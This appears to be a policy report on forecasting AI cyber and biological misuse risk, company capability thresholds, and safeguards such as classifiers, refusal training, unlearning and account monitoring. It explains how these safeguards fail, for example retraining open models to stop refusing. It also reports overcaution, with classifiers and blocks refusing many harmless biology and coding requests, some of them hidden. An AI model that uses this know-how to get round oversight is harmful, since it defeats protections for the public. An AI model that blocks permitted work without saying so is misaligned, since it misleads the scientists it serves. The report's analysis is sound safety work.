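In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, warned that the time left to prepare was months, not years. The agencies expected the most advanced models to surpass current cybersecurity expertise within that time, according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026).

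Intelligence agencies may know of attacks and tests that outsiders don't, which is a reason to take their warning seriously. But it is hard to say whether the warning came true, because the statement didn't define "know-how". Within six months of the statement, the Astra models defeated the Zero Energy range, which follows many best practices for cyber defence. The agencies were right if those practices count as prevailing know-how, but a stricter reading would also require a security team that watches for intruders, which the range lacked.

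A checkable forecast would name the event, the deadline and the probability. For example, the agencies could have forecast a 70% chance that by 31 December 2026 at least one model would, in five or more of ten runs, take over a test network with no planted weaknesses. Everyone would now agree that this has happened.

Officials could then score each forecast. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.81. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. A single score proves little, since unlikely events sometimes happen, but after 20 or 30 forecasts a ministry would know which forecasters' warnings deserve attention.

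Peter Haigh of the NCSC forecasts that open models will "likely" match the Astra models' cyber skills during 2027. This forecast is much better because it has a deadline and Help Net Security reports the reasoning behind it, which is that open models trail the frontier by four to six months. It still needs a definition of a match, such as solving Zero Energy in half of all runs at a stated cost. It also needs a probability for "likely". British intelligence analysts use the word to mean roughly 55–75%, but a reader can't tell whether Haigh meant the same.

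### Whether higher scores mean more harm

All these forecasts concern what models can do, and the main objection to using them is that rising test scores need not mean rising harm. METR's research partly supports this objection. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and an attack on a real company is messy. Their results also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of letting software check the outcome. Mathur reports that, according to AISI, an attacker also has to deal with the model's safeguards and monitoring, get into the network, and avoid or outpace the people defending it.

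Results from biology are another reason for doubt. Models' scores on virology questions rose quickly, but in the laboratory trial with 153 novices, those with AI completed the full sequence of tasks no more often than those without it.

In cybersecurity, though, some of the gains are already being applied to real software. CyberScoop reports that Palo Alto Networks, which had been testing Mythos Preview and other new models, issued advisories for 26 catalogued vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than five in a typical month. The company has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells protection against attacks, and it may have found more flaws partly because it searched harder. Still, a fivefold increase is large, and criminals can run the same kind of search on products whose makers haven't done so.

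Attackers are also using AI. The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days. These cases show that AI-assisted attacks can do serious damage, but we can't tell from the term "AI-assisted" how much the AI contributed, and three cases are too few to establish a trend.

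There is also some evidence of uplift in biology. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The result comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems. It is compatible with the trial's result, because writing a protocol is part of planning an attack, while the trial tested lab work. AI may remove the difficulty of planning an attack without making the lab work any easier.

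The objection is therefore much stronger for biology than for cyberattacks. In both fields, it rules out assuming that harm doubles whenever the horizon does. On the simple curve, a model's chance of completing a 40-hour attack changes like this:

| 50% time horizon | Chance of completing a 40-hour attack |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | 7% |
| 6 hours | 13% |
| 12 hours | 23% |
| 24 hours | 38% |
| 48 hours | 55% |
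| 96 hours | 71% |

The first doubling nearly doubles the attacker's chance of success, while the last raises it by less than a third. Harm could grow faster than the chance of success if cheaper attacks lead to many more attempts. It could also hardly grow at all if most attempts fail at another stage, such as getting the ransom paid.

A planner can make two forecasts, one for the capability and one for what happens if it arrives. Suppose she gives a 56% chance that models will reach a 40-hour time horizon by June 2028, and a 30% chance that serious attacks will double within a year if they do. The chance of both is about 17%. Someone who doubts that test scores predict real attacks can lower the second number without disputing the first, and the planner can correct each forecast separately as evidence comes in.

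### Stating a forecast for policy use

"AI could soon carry out major cyberattacks" gives a minister nothing to plan with. The invented example above could instead become:

There is a 10% chance that by November 2027 at least one publicly available model will have a 50% time horizon of 40 hours or more on cyber tasks, with 100 million tokens per task and its safeguards switched off. The probability rises to 56% by June 2028 and 90% by February 2030. There is a 10% chance that it never happens.

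The forecast should state the budget and the safeguards because either can change the result. The quantity it predicts must also be measurable. AISI's longest task in the spring of 2026 took 12 hours, so testers would have to build much longer ones to check whether the forecast came true.

The forecaster should say in advance which results would change the probabilities. Six months after the three-hour measurement, the best model should have a horizon of 12 hours if the doubling time is three months, about seven hours if it is 4.7 months, and five hours if it is eight. Suppose testers find 12 hours, and their measurements are typically off by about half a doubling in either direction. The planner can update the weights with Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by how well that doubling time predicted the result and then rescaling. If the chance of a later plateau is left at 10%, the weight on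 three months rises from 15% to about 32%, and the weight on eight months falls from 20% to about 2%. A result of seven hours would change the weights much less, because it lies between the predictions for the slower and faster rates.

A forecast also needs an expiry date. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC tells organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, capability grows almost sixfold in a year, so with annual reviews, officials would spend months relying on a forecast that the newest models had already exceeded. Reviewing the forecast every three months, and whenever a model clearly exceeds the trend, would suit that pace better.

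## Setting the thresholds that trigger safeguards

A forecast helps most when people have agreed in advance what to do if it comes true. A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which agreed safeguards must be in place, such as a 40-hour time horizon on cyber tasks. Ideally, it is based on a *risk threshold*, the level of expected harm or chance of disaster that a society refuses to accept. Ziosi and colleagues explain that risk managers normally decide how much risk is acceptable at the planning stage, before they analyse any particular risk. AI companies have mostly published capability thresholds without stating how much harm they would tolerate.

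### Four quantities to choose from

| Quantity | When it warns | How well it tracks risk | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Loosely | Outsiders can estimate it from the chips and the training time |
| Model capability | After training, before release | Better, but it ignores access and defences | Testers with access to the model |
| Expected harm | Before release, if the inputs exist | Best in principle | Anyone can check the arithmetic, but hardly anyone can check the inputs |
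| Observed harm | After people have been hurt | Directly, but AI's share is rarely clear | Police, banks and insurers |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer knows this number before training begins, so it provides the earliest warning. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a growing number of dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold. Training compute also doesn't count the compute used to run the model, although using more tokens can make the same model much more capable. Training compute is most useful for deciding which models to test.

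A capability threshold relies on those tests. Its main weakness is that the same ability can lead to very different amounts of harm, depending on who can use the model and how well the targets defend themselves. A threshold based on expected harm takes both into account, but somebody has to estimate the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage they would cause.

### Loss rates for everyday crime

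Observed harm is a good trigger for safeguards against fraud, because fraud is frequent enough to measure, but a poor one for safeguards against pandemics. Suppose a country's banks record 10,000 voice-cloning frauds a month. If only chance affected the count, it would stay within about 200 of that number in 95% of months, so a 10% rise would stand out immediately. Real counts vary more because of holidays and changes in reporting. But if a type of attack happens once in 20 years on average, even a doubling of the rate would go undetected.

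Waiting for evidence also does less harm when each loss is small. The FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2024, with reported losses of just over $70 million, according to Jackson and colleagues. That averages roughly $360 per complaint, although some victims lose far more.

A trigger might require banks to hold first payments to new recipients for 24 hours if impersonation losses exceed a set amount per customer for two months in a row. Nobody would have to prove that AI caused the increase, because the delay also works against human scammers.

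The trigger should be based on losses rather than attempts. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, observed 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and about four times as many, 1,130,393, in the same quarter of 2025, but these counts don't measure how many attacks worked. A loss rate makes no sense as a trigger for sexual images of children, because no rate is tolerable.

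### What the three companies have written

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for capabilities that could cause severe harm, has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic calls its chemical and biological levels CB-1 and CB-2, and Google DeepMind has a single level in each field. Anterola and colleagues collected the wording, which the table paraphrases. The OpenAI text dates from April 2025, the Google text from September 2025 and the Anthropic text from April 2026.

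| | Cyber | Chemical and biological |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without human help |
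| Anthropic, lower level | None | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, upper level | None | CB-2: gives significant help, for instance to expert teams with moderate resources, towards weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
| Google DeepMind, single level | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

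Two of the three companies have changed their rules or reportedly begun to since July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, but the company doesn't appear to have published a new version. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers for cyber and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so the CB-2 wording in the table is out of date. Anthropic had expected to revise that wording, and conceded in April that, on a literal reading, many existing models already gave significant help of this kind. The policy changes listed in the *Risk Report* don't include a cyber threshold.

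OpenAI bases its thresholds on what a model can do, while Google uses what would happen as a result. For OpenAI's, a tester can check whether a model automates an attack on a "reasonably" well-defended network, once someone has defined "reasonably". Checking Google's requires estimating harm with and without the model and agreeing on what "severe" means. The same model could therefore be High at OpenAI and below the threshold at Google without either company breaking its rules.

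Jackson and colleagues criticise the companies for using undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and for treating a threshold as a strict line when the evidence only supports probabilities. Some companies have used numbers. Magic's policy refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and an early version of OpenAI's framework counted a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped that number, and Jackson and colleagues found no explanation for the change.

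The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold depends on automation, although AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automates anything. The post also considers misuse relatively low-stakes when the developer controls access, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before it becomes large-scale, and the developer can then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for extortion gangs but much weaker for an engineered pathogen, where the first misuse may already be large-scale, and it doesn't apply to models with open weights.

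*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. The scores measure the written frameworks, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. A framework that combined the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could improve their frameworks a good deal by copying their competitors.

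### April 2026

Two releases in April 2026 show why it matters whether a threshold exists. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Both could complete The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs by OpenAI's count and three by AISI's.

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber and added safeguards, as its framework required. It also started a programme that gives trusted users wider access, and published the test results. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, had no cyber threshold. Earlier versions had described dangerous cyber abilities but postponed setting a level, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's Mythos Preview would have met OpenAI's definition of High, yet no formal procedure began.

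Anthropic gave only a limited group of partners access to Mythos models through Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that these partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July. The access restriction was voluntary, so Anthropic could have dropped it at any time without breaking a published commitment. A threshold gives outsiders a commitment to hold a company to, even if a company without one is just as careful.

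### When a developer cannot rule it out

In biology, companies have activated safeguards without establishing that a model had reached the threshold for them. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached CB-1 in May 2025. OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5 as having reached its High level, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had done so. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold.

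Anthropic's trials show why certainty is hard to get. Protocols written with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those written without it. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the true ratio for Opus 4.5 could easily have been above 2.

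Adding safeguards because a model might have crossed the threshold makes sense when they cost much less than the harm they could prevent. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost users $20 million, and leaving out necessary ones would allow $1 billion of expected harm. The company should then add them once the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds about 2%.

Precaution gradually makes the label less meaningful. If every new model counts as High because nobody can prove otherwise, the label no longer separates a model that might help a novice from one that certainly does. Anterola and colleagues tried to define a measurable minimum for biology but couldn't, because no existing test covers the whole attack, still has room for better models to score higher, and has been validated outside the company that uses it. They suggest basing a future trigger on uplift at the stages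 that hold attackers back, such as obtaining, stabilising and spreading the agent, since models already do very well at planning.

OpenAI used the same reasoning for cyber in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, then unreleased. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra as Critical, the first model to receive that designation. OpenAI explained that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

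GPT-6 Astra's results in outside tests mostly support this. But nobody was defending AISI's Zero Energy network, and the model solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges, so a sceptic could still dispute whether the results satisfy the words "many" and "well-protected". OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the evaluations and made the decision itself.

Since then, OpenAI has put more of the burden of proof on its own developers. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release. The company has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its standards. The reviewers are still internal, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

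### Allowing for what rivals do

Some frameworks let a developer judge a model by its *marginal risk*, meaning the harm it adds to what other available models already make possible. Under such a framework, a company may relax its safeguards if a rival has released an equally dangerous model without them. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI takes other developers' behaviour into account in this way.

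The argument for the clause is that if criminals can already download a model that breaks into company networks, refusing to answer questions about such attacks protects hardly anyone and inconveniences the security staff who need the answers. A strict company would also lose customers to a careless one, which could leave the public worse off.

But every company can make this argument at once. If society will tolerate $1 billion of added harm a year, and five companies each release a model that adds $300 million, each model is well below the limit, but together they add $1.5 billion. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the whole industry.

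Comparing each new model with earlier AI creates a similar problem over time. If each model gives attackers 20% more help than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the help has grown sixfold. Jackson and colleagues therefore object to this comparison and prefer to compare new models with people who have no AI. OpenAI's biology threshold avoids the problem by comparing models with the tools available in 2021.

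The clause would be easier to defend if a developer had to show that attackers could and would switch to the rival's model, and if no company could go below a common minimum. OpenAI has since moved towards a common minimum. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, it has proposed shared capability thresholds, and developers would have to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The stated aim is to keep cautious companies from suffering commercially. The proposal is mainly about keeping superintelligent systems under control, but the competitive problem is the same for misuse.

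### A threshold in dollars

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common cyber threshold from expected harm. They divided the estimated $500 billion a year in cybercrime losses among ten types of attack. For each type, they made assumptions about how many extra attempts public access to a model like Mythos Preview would cause, how often those attempts would succeed, and how much each success would cost.

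For password theft by phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20% more with it. If 12% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is

80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

| Type of attack | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | $7.2 billion |
| Fraudulent business emails | $15.0 billion |
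| Ransom attacks on small and medium-sized firms | $8.25 billion |
| Ransom attacks on large firms | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | $6.0 billion |
| Four kinds of elite attack | About $0.25 billion |
| Total | $67.9 billion |

They then asked how far a company would have to restrict access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. It would have to cut the harm to about 1.5% of the $67.9 billion a year they estimated for public access. They guess that ordinary filters would leave more than half of the harm in place, that limiting access to trusted customers would leave $0.32 billion, and that open weights would double the harm to $135.8 billion.

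All these figures depend on the authors' assumptions, as they acknowledge. They chose the ten baseline rows to total $500 billion, and they cite no measurements of how well each kind of access keeps criminals out. The permitted exposure would be about 7% if baseline harm were $100 billion, the low end of the interval, and about 0.7% if it were $1 trillion, the high end.

The calculation also sets the benefit of defensive AI to zero, although companies already use AI to filter phishing emails and fix flaws. The total would fall to $30.7 billion if defenders cancelled out three quarters of the added harm from the first four types of attack, and to $18.25 billion if they cancelled out all of it.

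The $1 billion limit is also a loose comparison. It comes from California's AI law, where it applies to damage from a single incident. The $67.9 billion is a total for a whole year, and most of it comes from crimes that cost thousands or hundreds of thousands of dollars each. A model could therefore exceed the limit in this calculation without ever contributing to an incident that counts as catastrophic under the law.

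Anterola and colleagues are most confident that public access exceeds the limit, because it does so across the whole range of baseline estimates, but this conclusion is less secure than it looks. For attacks on large firms, they used Mythos Preview's 60% success rate on The Last Ones, although their own stage-by-stage estimate is 8.4%. If we assume the lower rate, full defence against the simpler crimes and the $100 billion baseline, the added harm is only about $0.55 billion. This combination is optimistic, but none of the three assumptions is absurd.

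Some assumptions lower the estimate instead. The calculation counts only extra attempts, so it leaves out any help AI gives to phishing attempts that would have happened anyway. If those also succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, phishing alone would add another $16 billion.

The dollar figure is also nearly useless for setting a capability threshold. Most of the harm comes from simple crimes, so a model that never completes The Last Ones still adds $49.9 billion in harm, about 50 times the limit. By this measure, releasing much weaker models to the public was already unacceptable. The calculation is more useful as a list of what an auditor would need to measure, such as how often a criminal passes an identity check or takes over a legitimate customer's account.

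### One completed run

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed minimum threshold on a model's success rate on The Last Ones, not on the dollar figure. They would require stronger safeguards once that rate is distinguishable from zero, with 100 million tokens per run and a number of runs fixed in advance. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, they require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero.

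Requiring the lower end of the exact confidence interval for a model's success rate to be above zero has no effect as a precaution, because one completed run is always enough to meet it. A single success shows that the rate is above zero, however many runs fail. The lower end is about 0.25% after one success in ten runs and about 0.025% after one in 100.

That is still a clear rule, and both April models would have triggered it. But whether a model triggers it depends heavily on the number of runs. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 runs, a 63% chance in 100 runs and a 95% chance in 300. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold would argue for as few runs as possible.

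Either of two changes would make the confidence interval matter. The rule could require the interval's lower end to exceed a meaningful rate such as 5%, which would take three successes in ten runs. GPT-5.5 would then have triggered the rule on AISI's count but not on OpenAI's. Or safeguards could apply unless the upper end is below 5%. The developer would then need at least 72 runs with no successes to avoid safeguards, and could no longer improve its chances by doing fewer runs. The second version suits a dangerous capability better because safeguards stay on when evidence is lacking.

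Every leading model would now exceed either version of the threshold, so companies can't use it to decide when to strengthen their safeguards again. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose further thresholds for models that find vulnerabilities on their own and for models that break into well-defended targets. Anyone with a suitable cyber range can measure these abilities, but no authority can yet enforce a common minimum.

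### Phishing as a network of probabilities

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, want to replace the single line with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of factors joined by arrows, with probabilities that specify how each factor affects the next. Their example estimates how likely an employee is to open a malicious email, based on factors such as how well the AI writes and how well the company's filter works.

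A tiny network shows the method. In an experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, people clicked on 54% of phishing messages from an automated AI system, about the same as for human experts, and on 12% of ordinary ones. Suppose that AI writes 30% of the phishing emails sent to a company, and that the filter lets through 40% of those and 20% of the others. (These three numbers are invented.) The chance that an email leads to a click is

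0.30 × 0.40 × 0.54 + 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.12 ≈ 8%

If new evidence shows that AI now writes 60% of the emails, the same calculation gives 14%. If the company then installs a filter that lets through only 10% of the AI-written emails, the chance falls to 4%. The network also works backwards, from an outcome to its likely cause. With the original numbers, an email that someone clicked on has a 79% chance of being AI-written, even though AI wrote only 30% of those sent.

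A government could set its threshold at, say, a 10% chance of a click. When it saw the risk approaching that limit, it could weigh a better filter against stricter rules for the model. A capability threshold doesn't allow this comparison, because a better filter doesn't change what the model can do.

The method needs a lot of information, though. Jackson and colleagues have built only small illustrative networks, and they acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn a test score into a probability. Experts disagree about many of the numbers, and security companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate threats. Somebody also has to keep the network and its arrows up to date. A company could therefore dispute almost any result it didn't like. For now, the method seems better suited to choosing defences against frequent crimes than to deciding whether a company may release a model next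 week. It also can't determine how much risk is too much, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a decision for society.

### Setting an alert threshold

Safeguards take time to build, so preparation has to begin before a model reaches the capability threshold. It starts when the model reaches a lower level, the *alert threshold*. To set this level, a planner needs to know the time between tests (*I*), the preparation time (*L*) and the doubling time of the capability (*D*), all in months.

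In the worst case, models pass the alert threshold the day after a test. Nobody notices until the next test, *I* months later, and the safeguards are ready *L* months after that. Meanwhile, capability has grown by a factor of 2^((*I* + *L*)/*D*). For it to be no higher than the limit by then, it must have started at

alert threshold = limit ÷ 2^((*I* + *L*)/*D*)

If tests run every three months and preparation takes three months, capability has six months to grow. With a limit of 40 hours, the alert threshold is about 24 hours if capability doubles every eight months (growing by a factor of 1.7) and about 14 hours if it doubles every four months (a factor of 2.8).

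| Doubling time | Test every 3 months, prepare for 3 | Test every month, prepare for 3 | Test every 3 months, prepare for 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 hours | 28 hours | 11 hours |
| 4.7 months | 17 hours | 22 hours | 4 hours |
| 4 months | 14 hours | 20 hours | 3 hours |
| 3 months | 10 hours | 16 hours | 1¼ hours |

More frequent testing lets a planner wait longer before spending money on preparation, but a safeguard that takes a year to build lowers the alert threshold by far more than frequent testing raises it.

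Since nobody knows the doubling time, the planner also has to decide how much risk of being late she will accept. The forecast's invented weights gave a 15% chance to a doubling time of three months and a 25% chance to four. Under those weights, an alert at 14 hours is early enough 85% of the time, and an alert at 24 hours only 30% of the time. If she chooses 14 hours and the doubling time turns out to be eight months, the safeguards will be ready six to nine months before anyone needs them. That is a small drawback, particularly since the alert only starts the preparation and users needn't face any restrictions yet.

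The formula assumes accurate tests and smooth growth. If weak elicitation might hide half of a model's ability, the planner should halve the alert threshold. If a single new model might double the time horizon, she should halve it again. Together, these corrections lower the threshold from 14 hours to 3.5, just above the three-hour horizon of the best model in the forecasting example, so she should begin preparing almost immediately.

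OpenAI had far less notice with Astra, only 25 days between announcing that it couldn't rule out Critical capability and concluding that the model had reached it. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 15% in 25 days, so an alert that gives so little warning is only slightly below the limit. A developer can make up for a late alert by pausing, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presents control over the pace of development as part of the company's response. A government preparing hospitals and banks for the same capability can't count on a pause, because other developers may carry on and some publish their models' weights.

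## Choosing safeguards for the model and for access to it

When a model reaches a threshold, its developer has to decide which safeguards to apply. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan, Kara and colleagues, 2026), a review from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes five current practices. Developers can change the model by filtering its training data or training it further. They can also monitor how people use it and restrict who gets access. The fifth practice, testing before release, helps them decide how strong the other measures need to be.

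Changes to the model are stored in its weights, so they remain after release, though anyone who has the weights can try to undo them. Monitoring and access control run on the developer's computers, so they don't cover copies of the model run elsewhere. Someone who steals the weights can avoid both, so developers also need to protect the weights. The times below are rough estimates.

| Measure | Whom it mainly stops | Cost to legitimate users | Time to introduce | After release of the weights |
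|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | People who lack specialist knowledge | Specialists get a less knowledgeable assistant | Months, because it needs a new training run | Partly survives |
| Training the model to refuse | Novices | Some wrongful refusals | Weeks | Easy to remove |
| Classifiers | Novices and some skilled users | Wrongful refusals, possibly very many | Days to tighten, months to make precise | Lost |
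| Account monitoring | Repeat offenders and long operations | Less privacy, mistaken suspensions | Months to build, minutes to suspend an account | Lost |
| Identity checks and vetted access | Anonymous users | Paperwork, delays, exclusion of some honest users | Months to set up, then days or weeks per applicant | Lost |
| Protecting the weights | Thieves, from lone criminals to states | Little | Months to years | No longer useful |

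### Changing what the model knows and answers

Developers filter training data by removing hazardous documents, such as instructions for growing a dangerous virus, before training begins. *Position* (2026), a paper on how people could abuse AI safety techniques, explains that a model can't produce information missing from its training data unless someone teaches it later or supplies it in the conversation. The second exception is large because many models can now search the internet and read papers that users upload. Filtering therefore works best against people who wouldn't know which papers to look for.

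Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025) reports that filtering training data can reduce complex risks such as weapons advice, but not simpler problems such as offensive text, because the datasets are too large to clean completely. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks, because a programmer needs much the same knowledge to repair a flaw as to exploit it.

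Filtering can't help with a model that already exists, because it requires the developer to train a new one from scratch. It also affects every user. A vaccine researcher who passes an identity check still gets a model that knows little about viruses, unless the developer trains a second version for people like her.

*Position* objects that the same techniques could serve censors. Anyone who filters a public dataset can influence the models that other developers train on it, without those developers knowing. Filtering could usefully remove instructions for spreading a pathogen, but a government could also use it to remove accounts of a massacre it wanted people to forget. A law that requires filtering should therefore specify the hazardous material narrowly.

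*Unlearning* is meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, which would avoid the long wait. Bengio and colleagues warn that current methods can be fragile and damage the model's other abilities. In open-weight models, a little extra training can often restore what the developer removed.

Refusal training is faster: the developer trains the model on many dangerous requests paired with refusals and many harmless requests paired with helpful answers, adjusting the weights to make those responses more likely. The model still contains the dangerous knowledge, so this measure depends on the model recognising dangerous requests. It offers little protection after an open release, because people can retrain the model to stop refusing, as they have with thousands of models on Hugging Face.

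### Screening requests and answers

A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks users' requests to the main model or the main model's answers. It scores each text by how dangerous it seems, and the company blocks texts that score above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more attackers but also blocks more honest users.

Suppose a service uses a classifier to screen a million biology questions a week, of which 100 come from would-be attackers. At one cut-off, the classifier blocks 90 of the dangerous questions and 1% of the harmless ones. That is a good classifier, but it still blocks about 10,000 harmless questions, which make up more than 99% of the questions it blocks. A stricter cut-off might block 99 of the dangerous questions and 20% of the harmless ones. The service would then block nine more dangerous questions a week and about 190,000 more harmless ones.

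Those nine questions could justify the cost if one of them might lead to an epidemic, but not if the worst outcome were a slightly more convincing scam email, especially since banks would still have chances to stop the payment.

Skilled attackers make the choice harder because their questions resemble ordinary research. According to NDTV, the safeguards on Anthropic's 2025 models mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. Few honest users need help with that, so such a filter can be narrow. Once the company could no longer rule out that its models would help sophisticated users, it restricted many biological questions with both harmful and beneficial uses.

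### How access changed in 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model instead. Anthropic says it expected to block many harmless questions. It accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and the block let people in other fields use the model in the meantime.

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives some idea of how much safeguards can hinder legitimate users. Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the safeguards blocked or diverted its answers. If every affected question scored zero and was of average difficulty, the safeguards affected about 40% of the questions. Most people would see a far lower rate because they rarely ask graduate-level science questions, but a biology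 student might well see a similar one.

The safeguards lowered the score less on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The older Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks the safeguards diverted to it, and the overall pass rate was 22.0%. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The weaker model still completed some of them, so diverting a request is less of a loss to the user than refusing it.

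Anthropic also tightened its cyber safeguards by adding a new classifier when it redeployed Fable 5, and acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company says that Mythos 5, which it offers less widely, finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and that Fable 5's safeguards prevent it from giving attackers such unique help. If so, the classifiers provide much of the protection that a separate, weaker model would otherwise provide, so testing their robustness is especially important.

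Users need to know when a safeguard affects them. According to Fortune (2026), Fable 5 initially had hidden limits on requests about developing advanced AI models, and Anthropic apologised and agreed to make them visible. Hidden limits would also be a problem in biology or cybersecurity, where a scientist may rely on a deliberately weakened answer without realising. A scientist who gets an open refusal can complain or apply for wider access. Open refusals also give attackers some feedback, though that seems a smaller problem than misleading honest scientists.

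OpenAI had already added cyber safeguards and a trusted-access programme with GPT-5.5, and it tightened its controls again after the Hugging Face break-in. It now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including whenever its own staff use them with tools. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards wrongly refuse requests, so it is hard to say which company's customers have been affected more.

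John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in a syndicated story carried by NDTV that companies in this position make value judgements for the whole of society without democratic oversight. Choosing a classifier's cut-off is one of those judgements. Engineers can measure how many vaccine researchers it blocks for each attacker it stops, but technical expertise isn't enough to decide how many are too many.

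### Watching accounts

Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. One question about a company's login page is ordinary, but an account that scans thousands of them overnight should be reviewed. Software flags suspicious accounts, and investigators decide whether to suspend them and whom to warn.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows both the value of monitoring and its main limit, which is that detection can come late. Anthropic disrupted an espionage operation that it links to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard and that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. By then, the operators had used AI to extract and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Late detection of a hacking campaign still protects the next victim, but someone planning a biological attack might already have obtained everything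 they needed.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, biosecurity specialist David Stiefel is encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted the misuse described in its report and then improved its safeguards. He concludes that the risks in the report remain manageable. His conclusion is fair for those cases, but the report can't include any misuse that Anthropic missed.

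### Vetting users

Identity checks make it harder for suspended users to return under another name. With vetted access, applicants show who they are, where they work and why they need the model, and the company lifts some restrictions for those it approves. The same process can give defenders early access to a new model.

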